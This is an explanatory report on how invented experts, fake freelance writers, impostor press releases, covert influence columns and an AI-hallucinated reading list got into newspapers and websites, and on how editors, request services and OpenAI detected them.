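Alenichev has collected hundreds of AI images that aid agencies used. He thinks organisations are considering them because they are cheap and don't require consent. The United Nations took down a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict after the Guardian asked about it, while a Plan International video with AI imagery stayed online. Benest, who works for the International Broadcasting Trust, says charities are certainly making more AI pictures themselves, but it is unclear how much they use AI stock images. He says cuts to aid budgets have put fundraising teams under pressure, and that some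 charities have labelled their AI images clearly.

Benest writes that the stock libraries clearly mark these pictures as AI, so a charity that buys one knows what it is getting. Charities also supply pictures to newsrooms, where an editor may see only the charity's name in the credit and not know that the picture is AI-made. Readers would learn that it is only if the charity passed on the library's label and the newspaper printed it. Neither PetaPixel nor Benest describes a newspaper that published such a picture as a photograph, so the risk remains unmeasured.

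## How do press releases bring invented experts and events into print?

A press release can come from someone falsely using a company's name and quote an expert the sender invented, whereas the charities and police forces that send pictures to newsrooms are real organisations.

Releases and expert comment reach reporters through press-release wires, through emails from PR firms, and through journalist-request services such as Qwoted, ResponseSource and Pressflow.

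| Route | Who checks the sender | What the check covers | What it leaves to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press-release wire | The wire, mainly when a customer opens an account | Whether the customer really represents the company | Whether the claims are true and the people quoted exist |
| PR firm's email | Nobody | Nothing | Everything, including whether the firm exists |
| Journalist-request service | The service, at sign-up and sometimes afterwards | At ResponseSource, whether the organisation is legitimate; at Qwoted, the user's identity and credentials too | Whether the named expert wrote the answer and knows the subject |

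### A false announcement on a wire

Business Wire, PR Newswire and GlobeNewswire, three of the largest wires, carry company news that can move share prices. Traders and their software may act on a release within seconds, so an impostor's release can move a market before anyone calls the company.

On 13 September 2021, GlobeNewswire distributed a release headed "Walmart Announces Major Partnership With Litecoin (LTC)". According to the release, the American retailer would accept Litecoin, a cryptocurrency, as payment. The release included a quotation attributed to Walmart's chief executive, Doug McMillon, according to Morris (2021), in *Cryptos crash after Walmart says it doesn’t plan to start accepting Litecoin*. Walmart (2021) responded that it had known nothing about the release and had no relationship with Litecoin.

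Whoever sent the fake Walmart release had opened a GlobeNewswire account in the name of "Walmart, Inc.", with a domain that added "-corp" to the company's name. Cryptonewz (2021) reported that the domain belonged to a squatter and that this was the account's first release. The release gave an email address for Walmart's head of public relations, but a message sent there shortly before noon bounced. By then the hoax was already public.

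Litecoin rose from around $170 to more than $228 after a fake press release announced a partnership with Walmart, according to SlashGear's *Fake Walmart Litecoin Partnership Claim Briefly Pumps LTC*. By 11:06 that morning in New York, it was down on the day. In the meantime, the Litecoin Foundation's Twitter account had shared the story because a member of its social media team was "a little too eager". A reporter who looked to the foundation for confirmation would therefore have found it, but the foundation knew no more than other readers of the release, and only Walmart could have settled the matter.

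GlobeNewswire withdrew the release and told journalists to disregard it. In a statement carried by Fox Business' *GlobeNewswire blames Walmart-Litecoin fakery on 'fraudulent user account'*, the company said that this had never happened before and that it had introduced "enhanced authentication" steps. Better authentication should make it harder to impersonate Walmart, but it does not stop a customer using its real identity from sending out a release with an invented expert in it.

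A paid release can also get onto a newspaper's website without any reporter reading it. Some publishers take a feed of releases, and software posts each one in the site's usual design, under a notice that it is third-party content produced without the newsroom. The notice is accurate, but readers can easily miss it. In search results, they may see only the headline and the newspaper's name.

### AI help in genuine releases

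Many companies now use AI to write accurate announcements. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, examined 537,413 corporate press releases and estimated that by late 2024 AI systems had written or modified up to 24% of the text. They calculated which mixture of human and AI writing best matched the word frequencies of the whole collection, rather than classifying each release.

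This estimate doesn't measure fabrication. A truthful report of a company's results counts toward the 24% if a chatbot tidied it up. The Walmart release, sent the year before ChatGPT appeared, would not count if its author wrote it without AI.

AI has made it much easier to invent a person. In a few minutes, the software can produce a face, a biography and an opinion on almost anything.

### The first invented experts

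The British trade magazine Press Gazette began to investigate invented experts in April 2025. In *Virtual reality*, Waugh (2025) looked closely at two of them.

"Rebecca Leigh", supposedly a biochemist and science educator, wrote for an essay-writing company called Academized. She had offered reporters comments on avocados, employee benefits, business degrees and music streaming, and Fortune had quoted her on "loud budgeting". She stopped replying when Press Gazette asked for either proof of her expertise or a picture of herself with a hand in front of her face, which would have been hard to make with an image generator. Academized then said that the profile described one of its writers, but that the name and photograph were not real because it guarantees its writers anonymity. A real person may well have written the comments, but Fortune's readers could not have known who it was.

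The other, "Barbara Santini", was supposedly a psychologist in London. Vogue, the Telegraph, The Sun and many others had quoted her, as had the BBC in an article about how AI responds to Rorschach inkblots. She appeared online mainly on the website of a sex toy company, Peaches and Screams. Press Gazette could not find her on the professional registers of psychologists, and she said she was "unable to take calls". When the magazine's editor asked for her credentials, she threatened legal action.

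Press Gazette was at first careful not to say that Santini was invented, but by June it was reporting that she did not exist. Waugh (2025) explained in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* that a PR working for the businesses whose sites featured her had got her quoted by answering reporters' requests.

Newsrooms had already had a warning about Peaches and Screams in 2023, when the news site Byline Times wrote about "Charlotte Cremers", supposedly a London GP, who offered comments through ResponseSource in exchange for a link to the shop. Byline Times could not find her on the general medical register. This is strong evidence that she was not a practising GP, since nobody can legally practise as one in Britain without being on it. Two years later The Sun still had her comments online in an article about "reasons you might be turning blue", a symptom that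 can be a medical emergency.

### Agencies that nobody could reach

Unlike Santini and Cremers, who answered requests from reporters, three linked agencies, Signal the News, Relay the Update and Inform the Audience, sent releases that nobody had asked for. Waugh (2025) reports in *Dubious PR agencies are bombarding journalists with fake content* that their websites had identical designs and linked to Romanian companies, and that two still displayed the words "Buy full template". The agencies kept changing their email addresses, so reporters could not block them for long.

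Their releases quoted people such as "Pete Nelson", a former police officer, and "Daniel Harris", a chef. Both supposedly had decades of experience but left hardly any trace online. Stories with these and similar sources ran in the New York Post, the Daily Express, the Daily Mirror and five regional titles.

One Signal the News campaign, used widely by national and regional papers, consisted of stories about lottery winners who had lost their tickets. The winners had no social media presence and did not answer Press Gazette's emails, but the agency insisted that they were real. The lack of an online profile is weaker evidence here than it would be for a doctor, because lottery winners have good reasons to keep quiet and there is no register of people who lose tickets. Still, Signal the News could have settled the question by putting a reporter in touch with one of them. When Press Gazette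 later challenged the three agencies about AI-written releases and "fake people", none of their staff responded.

Lisa Minot, The Sun's head of travel, became interested in a press release that named a former British Airways pilot. She asked several of the supposed PRs for proof that the pilot was real, but none replied. She rejected the story without having to prove that the pilot was invented, and her team now immediately rejects anything from the company behind the release.

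Software can do most of an agency's work. *How to spot fake AI-written press releases* (Waugh, 2025) describes Olivia Brown, a tool made by the company Search Intelligence that suggests topics, writes press releases and emails them to journalists. Its sister company, Digital PR, boasts that its team sends "tens of millions of emails every month". Even ten million a month would be about 330,000 a day. A release sent to 5,000 reporters counts as 5,000 emails, and a tool like this can distribute a true story just as well as a false one. But because sending emails costs almost nothing, a release can be worthwhile for an agency even if nearly every recipient ignores it.

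By January 2026 Press Gazette had a list of more than 50 apparently invented experts, who had featured more than 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and online titles over several years. Waugh (2026) explained in *Named* that the list left out real people who claimed expertise they didn't have.

More than 20 of the experts came from three related companies, MyJobQuote, PriceYourJob and HomeHow, and gave advice on topics from gardening to interior design. None of them had a LinkedIn profile or offered a way to book their services, which is unusual for an interior designer. Press Gazette also compiled a dossier of more than 500 stories that were based on MyJobQuote's releases and contained fake or misleading comment. If those stories are all among the 1,000, one company's releases account for about half the total. A month later, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) reported another batch of likely fakes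 in *Faces of fakery*, after examining articles from five British titles that had published such material before.

### Why a company would invent an expert

Search engines such as Google tend to rank a website higher if reputable sites link to it. A link from a national newspaper is therefore worth money to an online shop, and the search-engine optimisation (SEO) trade exists to obtain such links. A shop that supplies a reporter with a therapist's view free of charge gets a link, or at least a mention, in return.

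A shop could hire a real therapist to provide comments, but therapists take time to answer, have reputations to protect and may decline to discuss subjects outside their expertise. Laura Purkess, consumer features editor at The Sun, told Press Gazette about a PR who used no surname and often sent three or more ready-written comments on virtually any subject within an hour of a request.

George Driscoll, a PR manager at the payments company Remitly, came across one of the people behind such comments. He had asked for comment on food trends, and a pastry chef with a recipe blog sent a good reply. He couldn't find much about her on social media, so he saved her number and looked at her WhatsApp profile. The photograph was of a man, and a reverse image search showed he did SEO work for the blog.

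The search for links also helps explain why so much of this material is trivial. In the subject line of one release from the linked agencies, a chef offered to reveal a £1 product that cleans burnt pans. The sender wants the link, so the advice has to be good enough to print but doesn't have to be right. That hardly matters for burnt pans, but it matters much more when the expert is supposed to be a doctor.

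The company that benefits may not know how its agency obtained the links. Waugh describes Plumbworld, Ski Vertigo and Edit Suits as British businesses that appear to have employed unscrupulous SEO firms. *Fake experts expose trust risks for journalists and PRs* (2026), published in the PR trade magazine Communicate, also linked several businesses to outside SEO agencies. However, Plumbworld, a bathroom retailer, ought to know whether it has a wellness adviser, and it did not respond to questions about "Charlotte Hughes", who had appeared in the Mirror and the Express in that role.

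### What the request services verify

Tom Ritchie, the president of ResponseSource, told Press Gazette that the company runs background checks on new clients to verify that each is a legitimate organisation able to represent itself or its own clients. A real shop that quotes an invented psychologist could pass that check. The company also says that its moderators "verify every single request", but a request is what the reporter posts, so that check doesn't seem to cover the answers reporters receive.

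Qwoted checks the person more closely. It disabled Santini's account shortly after it was created because of doubts about her credentials and where the account was being used. Co-founder Matt Kneller told Press Gazette that the main risk comes from email, where every pitch looks the same. Qwoted's users have to log in and be verified, and messages pass through its servers.

Screening accounts takes a lot of work. Qwoted has a human vetting team and software that flags accounts for behaviour such as sending a large number of pitches in a day. Waugh (2026) reports in *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content* that Qwoted deals with more than 15 violations a day and turns away 50 would-be clients. Some of the 50 are presumably the same people trying again. Pressflow, a smaller service, had 37 sign-ups within a couple of hours on 6 October 2025, after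 a colleague of its co-founder shared a link on X. It rejected 25 of them because it doubted they were authentic, including a nutritionist pictured behind what appeared to be a three-foot banana.

A service can verify that a person exists and still pass on words the person never said. Shelby Bridges of Qwoted describes business owners who hand their accounts to an assistant, who then answers reporters' questions with ChatGPT. These owners would pass an identity check. Some reporters have told Qwoted's chief executive, Dan Simon, that they don't mind if a real expert uses ChatGPT on their own commentary. That seems defensible when the expert has read the result and stands by it, but the owners Bridges describes may never see the answers.

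Bridges says the easiest fakes to spot are people with a narrow field who suddenly comment on unrelated subjects. "Dan Brown" of Handy Cleaners, a London cleaning company, has given advice on human resources and smelly gym clothes. He still appeared more than 40 times in mainstream publications. Neither he nor the company responded when Press Gazette tried to verify his identity. A reporter who asks about gym clothes sees only a sensible answer from a cleaner, but a service can also see the cleaner's other pitches.

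Qwoted also banned "James Allen" of Billpin, whom CBS News, the New York Post and Business Insider had featured as a finance expert. He had failed Qwoted's verification and repeatedly submitted AI-generated comments. His LinkedIn profile has since disappeared, and Billpin's website is blank.

### "Dr Eleni Nicolaou"

In September 2026, Qwoted removed the profile of "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus. She was also "expert in residence" at Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Waugh (2026) reports in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that news outlets around the world had quoted her more than 30 times in a few months.

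Forbes used her advice on home offices in May and on low-effort self-care in July. Netmums published her advice on what colour to paint a nursery. Tobitt (2026) noted in *AI in journalism* that Glamour quoted her on "crying therapy" and Parade quoted her on how to retire. An article with her views on morning sunlight ran on Tom's Guide and apparently on Yahoo as well, so her 30 or so appearances probably came from fewer than 30 reporters deciding to trust her.

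The blog Have Clothes, Will Travel quoted her in an article on how the colour of a room affects an anxious dog, a subject she also advised Vice readers on. She said that dogs "may not see color the way we do", but that this doesn't mean colour has no effect on them. Comments like this were easy to use because few editors would object to them or know how to check them. The blog introduced her as "an art therapist and creative wellness expert with Davincified", which gave the company its mention.

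A reporter who looked her up would have found profiles on Facebook and LinkedIn as well as the one at Davincified. But everything on the Facebook and LinkedIn profiles led back to Davincified, so they added no independent evidence of who she was. Press Gazette found no sign online of her practice in Cyprus, and she did not respond to emails and social media messages asking her to verify her identity.

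The magazine's analysis also suggested that AI had generated Eleni Nicolaou's profile photograph and much of her output. Neither would prove much alone, since a real therapist might use an AI portrait and let a chatbot write her emails. The false details on her Qwoted profile, the missing practice and the silence are harder to explain. Press Gazette reports that it could not verify that she exists, but stops just short of saying that she doesn't.

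Most of what Nicolaou said was harmless, but she also talked about her work with patients. In an article on how psychologists change lives, on a site called Psychology, she described helping someone "finally feel their grief". If she is invented, so is that episode, and readers deciding whether to seek therapy may have taken it as evidence that therapy works.

Qwoted's vetting did not keep her out, although the service had caught Santini quickly. She may have been harder to notice because she mostly kept to art, colour and well-being, whereas Dan Brown moved from dishwashers to human resources.

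### How publishers responded

News UK, Reach and Yahoo News removed stories from their archives after the investigation, Press Gazette reported. Reach, which owns the Mirror, the Express and many regional titles, said in September 2025 that it would use a much shorter list of approved experts, and admitted that this was "not ideal". Minot said she would deal only with PRs she knew personally or whose companies she knew existed. Such rules keep out invented experts, but they make it harder for real specialists and small, honest PR firms to reach journalists who don't already know them.

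The press regulator IPSO reminded its members that they are accountable for what they publish and must make sure their sources are accurate. By January 2026 publishers had deleted many of the stories based on MyJobQuote's releases, but far from all. The company may still be benefiting in search results from stories that remain online with their links intact.

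## How do writers who do not exist get published?

An invented writer supplies a whole article, including the people it quotes, rather than the few sentences a reporter gets from an invented expert. An editor who doesn't know a freelancer usually judges them by a pitch (a short proposal for a story) and by links to earlier work. A chatbot can write the pitch in seconds and the article in minutes, but it can't place an article on a real news site. A fraudster therefore has to get past one editor before they have genuine links to show others.

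Many editors now receive pitches that they believe a chatbot wrote. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* quotes a desk head at a British tabloid describing a "blizzard" of them, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, by an editor at a science publication, describes an influx there too. The wording of a pitch is weak evidence of fraud, because honest reporters may also use chatbots to tidy up their pitches. It matters more whether the writer is who they claim to be and whether the interviews took place.

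### "Margaux Blanchard"

Wired, the American technology magazine, published an article by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard on 7 May 2025. *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025) quotes at length from the magazine's own account, which describes an ordinary commission. The editor discussed the framing and the fee with the writer and assigned the story. During editing, the writer "accepted suggestions and responded to notes promptly and amiably".

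Problems first arose over payment. Over the next several days, the writer could not give Wired enough information to be entered in its payment system, and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor became suspicious and ran the story through two AI detectors, but neither flagged it as AI-generated. Wired then examined the story's details more closely, concluded that it was "an AI fabrication" and removed it.

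According to Tobitt, Wired also admitted that the story had not had a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both. A fact-checker would normally have asked how to reach the people in the story. That question might have kept the story from being published, since most of Blanchard's published articles contained case studies of named people whose details Press Gazette could not verify online.

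The payment process caught the invented writer, which the fact-check should have done, but only by accident. Payment requires details that belong to a real person, such as a legal name and a bank account. But an accounts department usually asks for them after the editor has accepted the work, and Wired had already put the story online.

Wired removed its article in May but did not explain why until August. In the meantime, Blanchard's work stayed up at other publications, including Business Insider, the San Francisco site SFGate and the art and culture magazine Cone. An editor who looked up Blanchard that summer would have found several respectable credits.

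Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, found a pitch from Blanchard suspicious and alerted Press Gazette, which began to look at the published articles. The publications then removed them. Techdirt reports that one story Blanchard offered to editors was about Gravemont, supposedly "a decommissioned mining town in rural Colorado". Inventing a town was careless because editors can easily check a map, whereas a writer with no trace online may still be real.

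Business Insider found that the problem went well beyond Blanchard. Its editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told staff that a freelance contributor had misrepresented their identity in two first-person essays. The site then reviewed its other first-person essays and removed 38 in total because of concerns about "the authors' identity or veracity". The Washington Post reported that Business Insider had also taken down the author pages of 19 people. Heller said no news articles or videos had the same problem.

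We can't conclude that all 38 essays were fabricated, or that AI wrote them. An outlet that can't confirm who an author is may remove an honest essay along with the false ones. But it makes sense that the problem arose with personal essays. A writer describing parenthood or work is often the only witness to what happened, so a fact-checker who doubts the story may have nobody else to call.

### How one byline earns the next

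Blanchard's published articles served as references. An editor who sees a link to Business Insider rarely calls the editor there, because the published article seems to confirm that the writer is real. It shows only that another editor accepted the work, and that editor may have relied on an earlier link. Picture agencies make the same mistake when each assumes that the previous one examined the picture.

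A search also gives a lopsided view of a writer's record, because it shows the fake articles that editors published but usually not the ones they recognized and rejected. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, learned this in April 2026, after it published an opinion column about the gig economy by a fake author. The opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, grew suspicious when the writer's invoice carried a different name. He then searched for the writer together with a company from the résumé, and found another editor who had dealt with the same person and recognized the fraud before publishing anything.

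Edwards also tried the social media links in the writer's email signature, which were all dead or nonexistent, and found that AI had generated the headshot. These checks took no special skill, but he had no reason to make them while he trusted the writer. He later pulled three more planned columns because he noticed similar signs in them.

Some links in a writer's list of credits don't show that an editor accepted the work. Daily Kos, a progressive American news site, has a community section where anyone can sign up and post without staff review. Posts there have a Daily Kos web address, like staff articles, so the two are easy to confuse in a list of credits.

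Some publishers invent the writers themselves. Ventures Media, which publishes Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium, used fake journalist profiles with AI-generated pictures, and one of them, "Claire De Wilde", accounted for just under half the articles that Marie Claire Belgique had published by June 2025. The publisher called this a test. The owner of Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, admitted that before May 2026 it had used contributor bylines that did not identify real people, some with false credentials. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) reported that attempts to contact all the reporters and editors of We News, a Canadian site, returned error messages. They included its prolific Quebec correspondent, "Geneviève Tremblay".

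These editors' own companies had created the bylines, so the editors were not victims of fraud. But the bylines misled readers, and they might also lead a reporter to mistake Tremblay for a colleague in Quebec.

### "Victoria Goldiee"

In 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, the executive editor of The Local, a Toronto magazine, put out an open call for stories about the privatisation of health care. The magazine's previous open call, more than a year earlier, had drawn the usual mixture of ideas, "all recognizably human". This time pitches flooded in from around the world. One of the most promising came from Victoria Goldiee, who proposed a story about "membership medicine".

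In a passage quoted by The Tyee (2026), Hune-Brown wrote that Goldiee's earlier work "painted the picture of an ambitious young freelancer on the rise". He accepted the pitch, but then began to wonder whether she was really in Toronto. She listed publications in several countries and said she had already done several interviews for the story, which is more work than most freelancers do before they know they will be paid.

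He searched the Canadian publications she claimed to have written for and found no trace of her. A doctor she said she had interviewed denied ever speaking to her. He then contacted people she had quoted in articles other outlets had published, and they also said they had never spoken to her.

Press Gazette couldn't trace most of the people in Blanchard's stories, so it could never be entirely sure that they didn't exist. Goldiee instead attributed quotes to real professionals. This would have made her articles look more credible in a quick search, because the professor or doctor was there with the right title, but it also meant that an editor could call those people and they could deny having given the interview.

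Four publications took down her work:

| Publication | Article | What the publication or its source said |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | First-person essay on how people share music in the UK | It removed the essay for "editorial standards reasons" |
| Outrider, a non-profit | Climate change memes (2024) | The article did not meet its standards; a professor quoted in it said she had not spoken to any reporter about that research |
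| Dwell, an architecture title | Home design | It retracted the article after an investigation and apologised to the sources cited |
| Journal of the Law Society of Scotland | The future of law on Scotland's high streets | The editor believed that the quotations were "likely to be fabricated" |

The Outrider article shows that Goldiee had been getting work published since at least 2024. Some of the people misquoted in these articles might have complained earlier if they had seen them, but a professor has no reason to look for an interview she didn't give. Editors who rely on complaints may therefore not learn about false quotes for a long time.

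The Guardian's essay appeared a month before The Local's investigation and included the line "the future of our music is not written by algorithm". It would have been harder to check by phone, because much of a first-person essay depends on the writer's own account.

Hune-Brown also spoke to Goldiee on the phone and suspected that she was lying in each answer. Since someone did answer, she may well be a real person, under her own name or another, who made up interviews with a chatbot's help. Reporters invented interviews long before there were chatbots. Talking to a writer can show an editor that a human being is involved, but not that the article is true. When The Tyee asked a suspicious freelancer for a video call in 2026, the freelancer readily agreed.

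The Grind, a Toronto magazine of politics and culture, had an experience similar to The Local's. It delayed its food issue in June 2025 after one writer admitted that the people and places in an article about two restaurants were "fictional composites". Its editors strongly suspected that AI had written seven other articles they had commissioned. When they asked about sources, some of the writers supplied fake phone numbers. Calling a source is a more reliable check when the editor finds the number independently than when the writer provides it.

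### A real journalist's name

In September 2026, the journal Science removed an article called "Your heartbeat quietly shapes how your brain processes information" from its news section, according to Pharyngula's *WHY?* (2026). The byline named Caroline Williams, a British science journalist and author who does write about such subjects, but she had not written the article.

Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, recounts from the LinkedIn posts of the journalist, Williams, how somebody impersonated her and pitched stories to several editors at Science and its rival Nature. The stories suited Williams's usual field. Science bought one, published it and paid the impostor.

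Almost everything an editor could look up about Williams was true. She exists, her books are in shops, and she wrote the previous articles under her name. Checking her reputation more thoroughly would have made the pitch look better, but it could not have shown whether she sent the email.

*Something is rotten in the state of Science Writing* (Chernova, 2026) reports that the impostor contacted people whom Williams had interviewed before. If they replied in good faith, they might have told a fact-checker who phoned that they had been in touch with Caroline Williams. Phone calls like those that exposed Goldiee could therefore have made this fraud look more convincing. The payment system, which exposed Blanchard, did not stop the impostor from collecting the fee.

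The work itself contained warning signs. Chernova says that the pitches were badly written and that the article was so poor that the editor at Science did much of it himself. At Wired, by contrast, the writer was a pleasure to edit. A famous name probably helped here too, since an editor may blame an established author's weak draft on a bad week but would be quicker to doubt a newcomer.

The fraud came to light because one pitch reached a Nature editor who knew Williams personally and contacted the real Williams. This was partly luck, but any editor can make a similar check by writing to an address from the author's publisher or an older exchange rather than from the pitch.

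It isn't clear how much AI had to do with the affair. Cutts describes colleagues who assumed it was involved, and a chatbot would certainly make it easier to write to many editors about somebody else's speciality. But a person with some knowledge of the subject could have done it all without AI. The false name made the article fraudulent, and would have done so even if a person had written every sentence and all of them were accurate.

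Cutts expects this kind of fraud to make it harder for new people to get into science journalism, and The Tyee has a similar worry about outlets that exist partly to give unknown writers a chance. An editor who has been fooled may well prefer to commission writers with established names and require more proof from everyone else. Preferring established names would have kept Goldiee out, but it would have helped the false Williams, because the impostor was using an established writer's name.

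### Columns that nobody pays for

Opinion pages are easier to get into than news pages because a column is mostly argument and may have no interviewees for an editor to call. Outside contributors often write for free because they want readers more than a fee, and then no accounts department asks who they are. The Mississippi Free Press caught its fake columnist only because the writer sent an invoice. If the writer hadn't asked for payment, Edwards might have published the next column too.

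In September 2026, several Canadian websites took down articles by a columnist called Daniel Robson, saying that they could not verify his identity and that AI had probably generated him (Kestler-D'Amours, 2026, *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona*). Policy Options (2026), an online public policy magazine, was more cautious, saying it removed its Robson article because it could not resolve concerns about the contributor's identity.

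That is a sensible standard for a publisher. Proving that no real Daniel Robson wrote the column would be very difficult, but a magazine that vouches for its contributors doesn't need to, because a real writer can usually prove their identity quickly and Robson did not.

Robson dealt with editors by email, according to Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026). The Turkish outlet says Canadian publications were unaware of the deception until it uncovered it. Its article appeared on 29 September, but Policy Options had posted its explanation by the 24th. The reporters' questions may have prompted the magazine to look into Robson before their article was ready, or somebody else may have raised doubts as well.

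If Türkiye Today is right that the columns targeted Moroccan dissidents, a Canadian byline would have helped persuade readers as well as editors. Readers are more likely to take an attack on a dissident seriously from a columnist in Canada with no obvious stake in Moroccan politics than from the government the dissident has criticised. Each site that accepted Robson would also have made him look more like an established commentator to the next.

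The method is older than ChatGPT. In 2020 the Daily Beast exposed a network of at least 19 fake personas that had placed opinion columns in right-wing news sites as part of a propaganda campaign about the Middle East. PressProgress' *Post Millennial Journalist Was Created by a Computer* (2020) reports that one column ran in The Post Millennial, a Canadian site, in April 2020. The site stood by publishing the column even after it learned about the author. Its decision is understandable, since an argument may be sound whoever makes it, but readers of a column about foreign policy would surely want to know that its author was a front for somebody else.

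### "Bogus Bylines"

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI described an operation it named Bogus Bylines. People apparently working from Iran had invented seven writers and used them to place articles about the war between Iran and the United States. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that outlets had published or republished under the seven names between July 2025 and October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

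The seven included "Ervin B. Hoskins" and "Michael Harrison". According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), most were supposedly Americans interested in human rights and international affairs, though the biography of "Noah Lamington" placed him in New Zealand. Several had social media profiles. An editor who looked up Harrison could find him on Medium, X and Facebook, along with earlier articles and a professional biography that ChatGPT had written, but, as with "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", none of this was independent evidence that he existed.

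The operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's contributor guidelines, and asked how well the draft met them. They approved the changes it suggested, then had it write a covering email to the editor. A column prepared this way arrives at the right length and in the right tone, without the faults that normally lead an editor to reject an unknown writer.

Sources disagree about how many outlets published the articles. Antoniuk's summary of OpenAI's report gives roughly a dozen, mostly small and medium-sized publications. *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on The Washington Post's reporting, gives at least 20. If there were about a dozen, each ran eight articles on average. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 under four of the names, according to an NBC News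 count cited in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators therefore did not need to win over a new editor each time, because once an outlet had accepted one of their writers, they could go back to it and introduce another.

One column by "Hoskins" reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Gulf County, Florida (population about 15,000). PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon, had sent it, as it had sent the paper other columns for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, usually turned these down because his readers are mostly conservative. Сизов reports that he liked this one because he found it thoughtful and it did not attack President Trump harshly. He saw no need to check who Hoskins was because the paper had dealt with PeaceVoice for so long.

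Adlerstein did make an editorial judgement when he read the column with his own readers in mind and chose it over others. But he was judging the argument, and he left checking the author to PeaceVoice, which didn't know that Hoskins was invented. PeaceVoice already had a policy against AI-written work, but it hadn't helped, just as Der Spiegel's ban on AI images hadn't helped the magazine. PeaceVoice tightened its policy after OpenAI contacted it.

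A closer look at Hoskins might have turned up warning signs. OpenAI's online verification tool identified his photograph in the Star as an image made with the company's software. Location data for his social media accounts pointed to Iran, and Meta had removed his Instagram account in August, a month before the column ran. The name "Michael Harrison" had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Yet articles from the operation continued to appear until October. Small publications can hardly be expected to follow every announcement about fake accounts, and a warning about one name does not expose the other six.

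The articles were not necessarily false. Mina points out that such a column could make a legitimate criticism of American policy while hiding who had prepared it, so fact-checking might have found little to correct. The false information was in the byline and the biography below the text, which editors tend to check least.

The articles seem to have helped the operation more than its social media activity did. The same people also produced batches of comments in English and Persian, which got few likes or replies, whereas one of the outlets that ran their articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. That figure doesn't show how many people read the articles or were persuaded by them, but OpenAI also found that, in general, placing stories in established media reached a wider audience than fake accounts did.

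Researchers differ somewhat on how much AI contributed. OpenAI thought the operation "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because it helped them write English that legitimate outlets would accept. He said they would have struggled a lot more a few years ago. The 19 personas of 2020 show that a well-organised network could get columns published without ChatGPT, but Linvill is probably right that AI has changed who can do it. An operation that once needed several fluent English writers can now manage with people who type instructions in Persian.

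### Who was behind the names

It is much easier to show that a byline is false than to find out who used it.

| Name | What is established | What is inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Margaux Blanchard | The writer misrepresented their identity and could not provide the details needed for payment | Wired concluded that AI had fabricated its story; it is unclear who was responsible |
| Victoria Goldiee | Somebody answered the phone under that name; people quoted in her articles deny having spoken to her | Hune-Brown believes that she comes from Nigeria or still lives there |
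| The false Caroline Williams | Somebody else sold a story to Science in her name and received the fee | Who it was, and whether AI wrote the article |
| Daniel Robson | Several outlets could not verify that he exists | That AI generated him, and who wanted the columns published |
| The seven Bogus Bylines writers | ChatGPT users who wrote mainly in Persian invented them, apparently in Iran | OpenAI thinks a commercial firm ran the operation for hire, but has not identified it or a client |

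OpenAI had better evidence than any newsroom because it could read the operators' instructions to ChatGPT, but it did not attribute Bogus Bylines to the Iranian government. The subject matter would suit the government, and a firm that works for hire presumably has a client, but OpenAI could not name the firm or the client. An editor writing a correction could safely say little more than that the operation was based in Iran.

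Motives also mostly have to be inferred. Hune-Brown suggests an economic reason for Goldiee's deception, and whoever impersonated Williams took the money. A fee from a British or American magazine can be worth much more in a country with lower wages. The people behind Hoskins wanted readers and may never have asked the Star or PeaceVoice for payment. Editors who rely on invoices to reveal false names will therefore catch some writers who want money, but only after publication, and few who want influence.

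## How do syndicated pages and news aggregators spread a fabrication further?

Editors read the work of Victoria Goldiee and Ervin B. Hoskins before publishing it, but when a newspaper buys a finished page from a syndicator, its own journalists may not see it before publication. Aggregators can spread a story further, because their software can show it to millions of people without an editor reading it.

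### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times recommended 15 summer books by well-known authors. Ten of the books did not exist, according to Futurism's *Slop in Print*. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* reported that the fake books included *Tidewater*, supposedly Isabel Allende's first climate fiction novel, and *The Last Algorithm*, supposedly a thriller by Andy Weir. The Philadelphia Inquirer had printed the same list three days earlier.

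Both papers had bought the list as part of "Heat Index", a summer supplement from King Features. The publisher Hearst owns this syndicator, which also distributes columns, advice features and comics such as "Blondie".

| Who handled the supplement | What they did | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer | Put it together with AI | The AI's answers, which he did not check |
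| King Features | Sold it to newspapers | Its ban on AI-made material, and freelancers' honesty about using AI |
| The Sun-Times | Put it in the Sunday paper | An editing process at King Features |
| The Inquirer | Printed it with the paper's name on the cover | A supplier it had used for more than 40 years |

Victor Lim of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there had reviewed the supplement. The paper had not reviewed earlier inserts from King Features either. Lim said "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process" because the inserts came from a newspaper publisher. He said the paper would now require its own editors to oversee such material.

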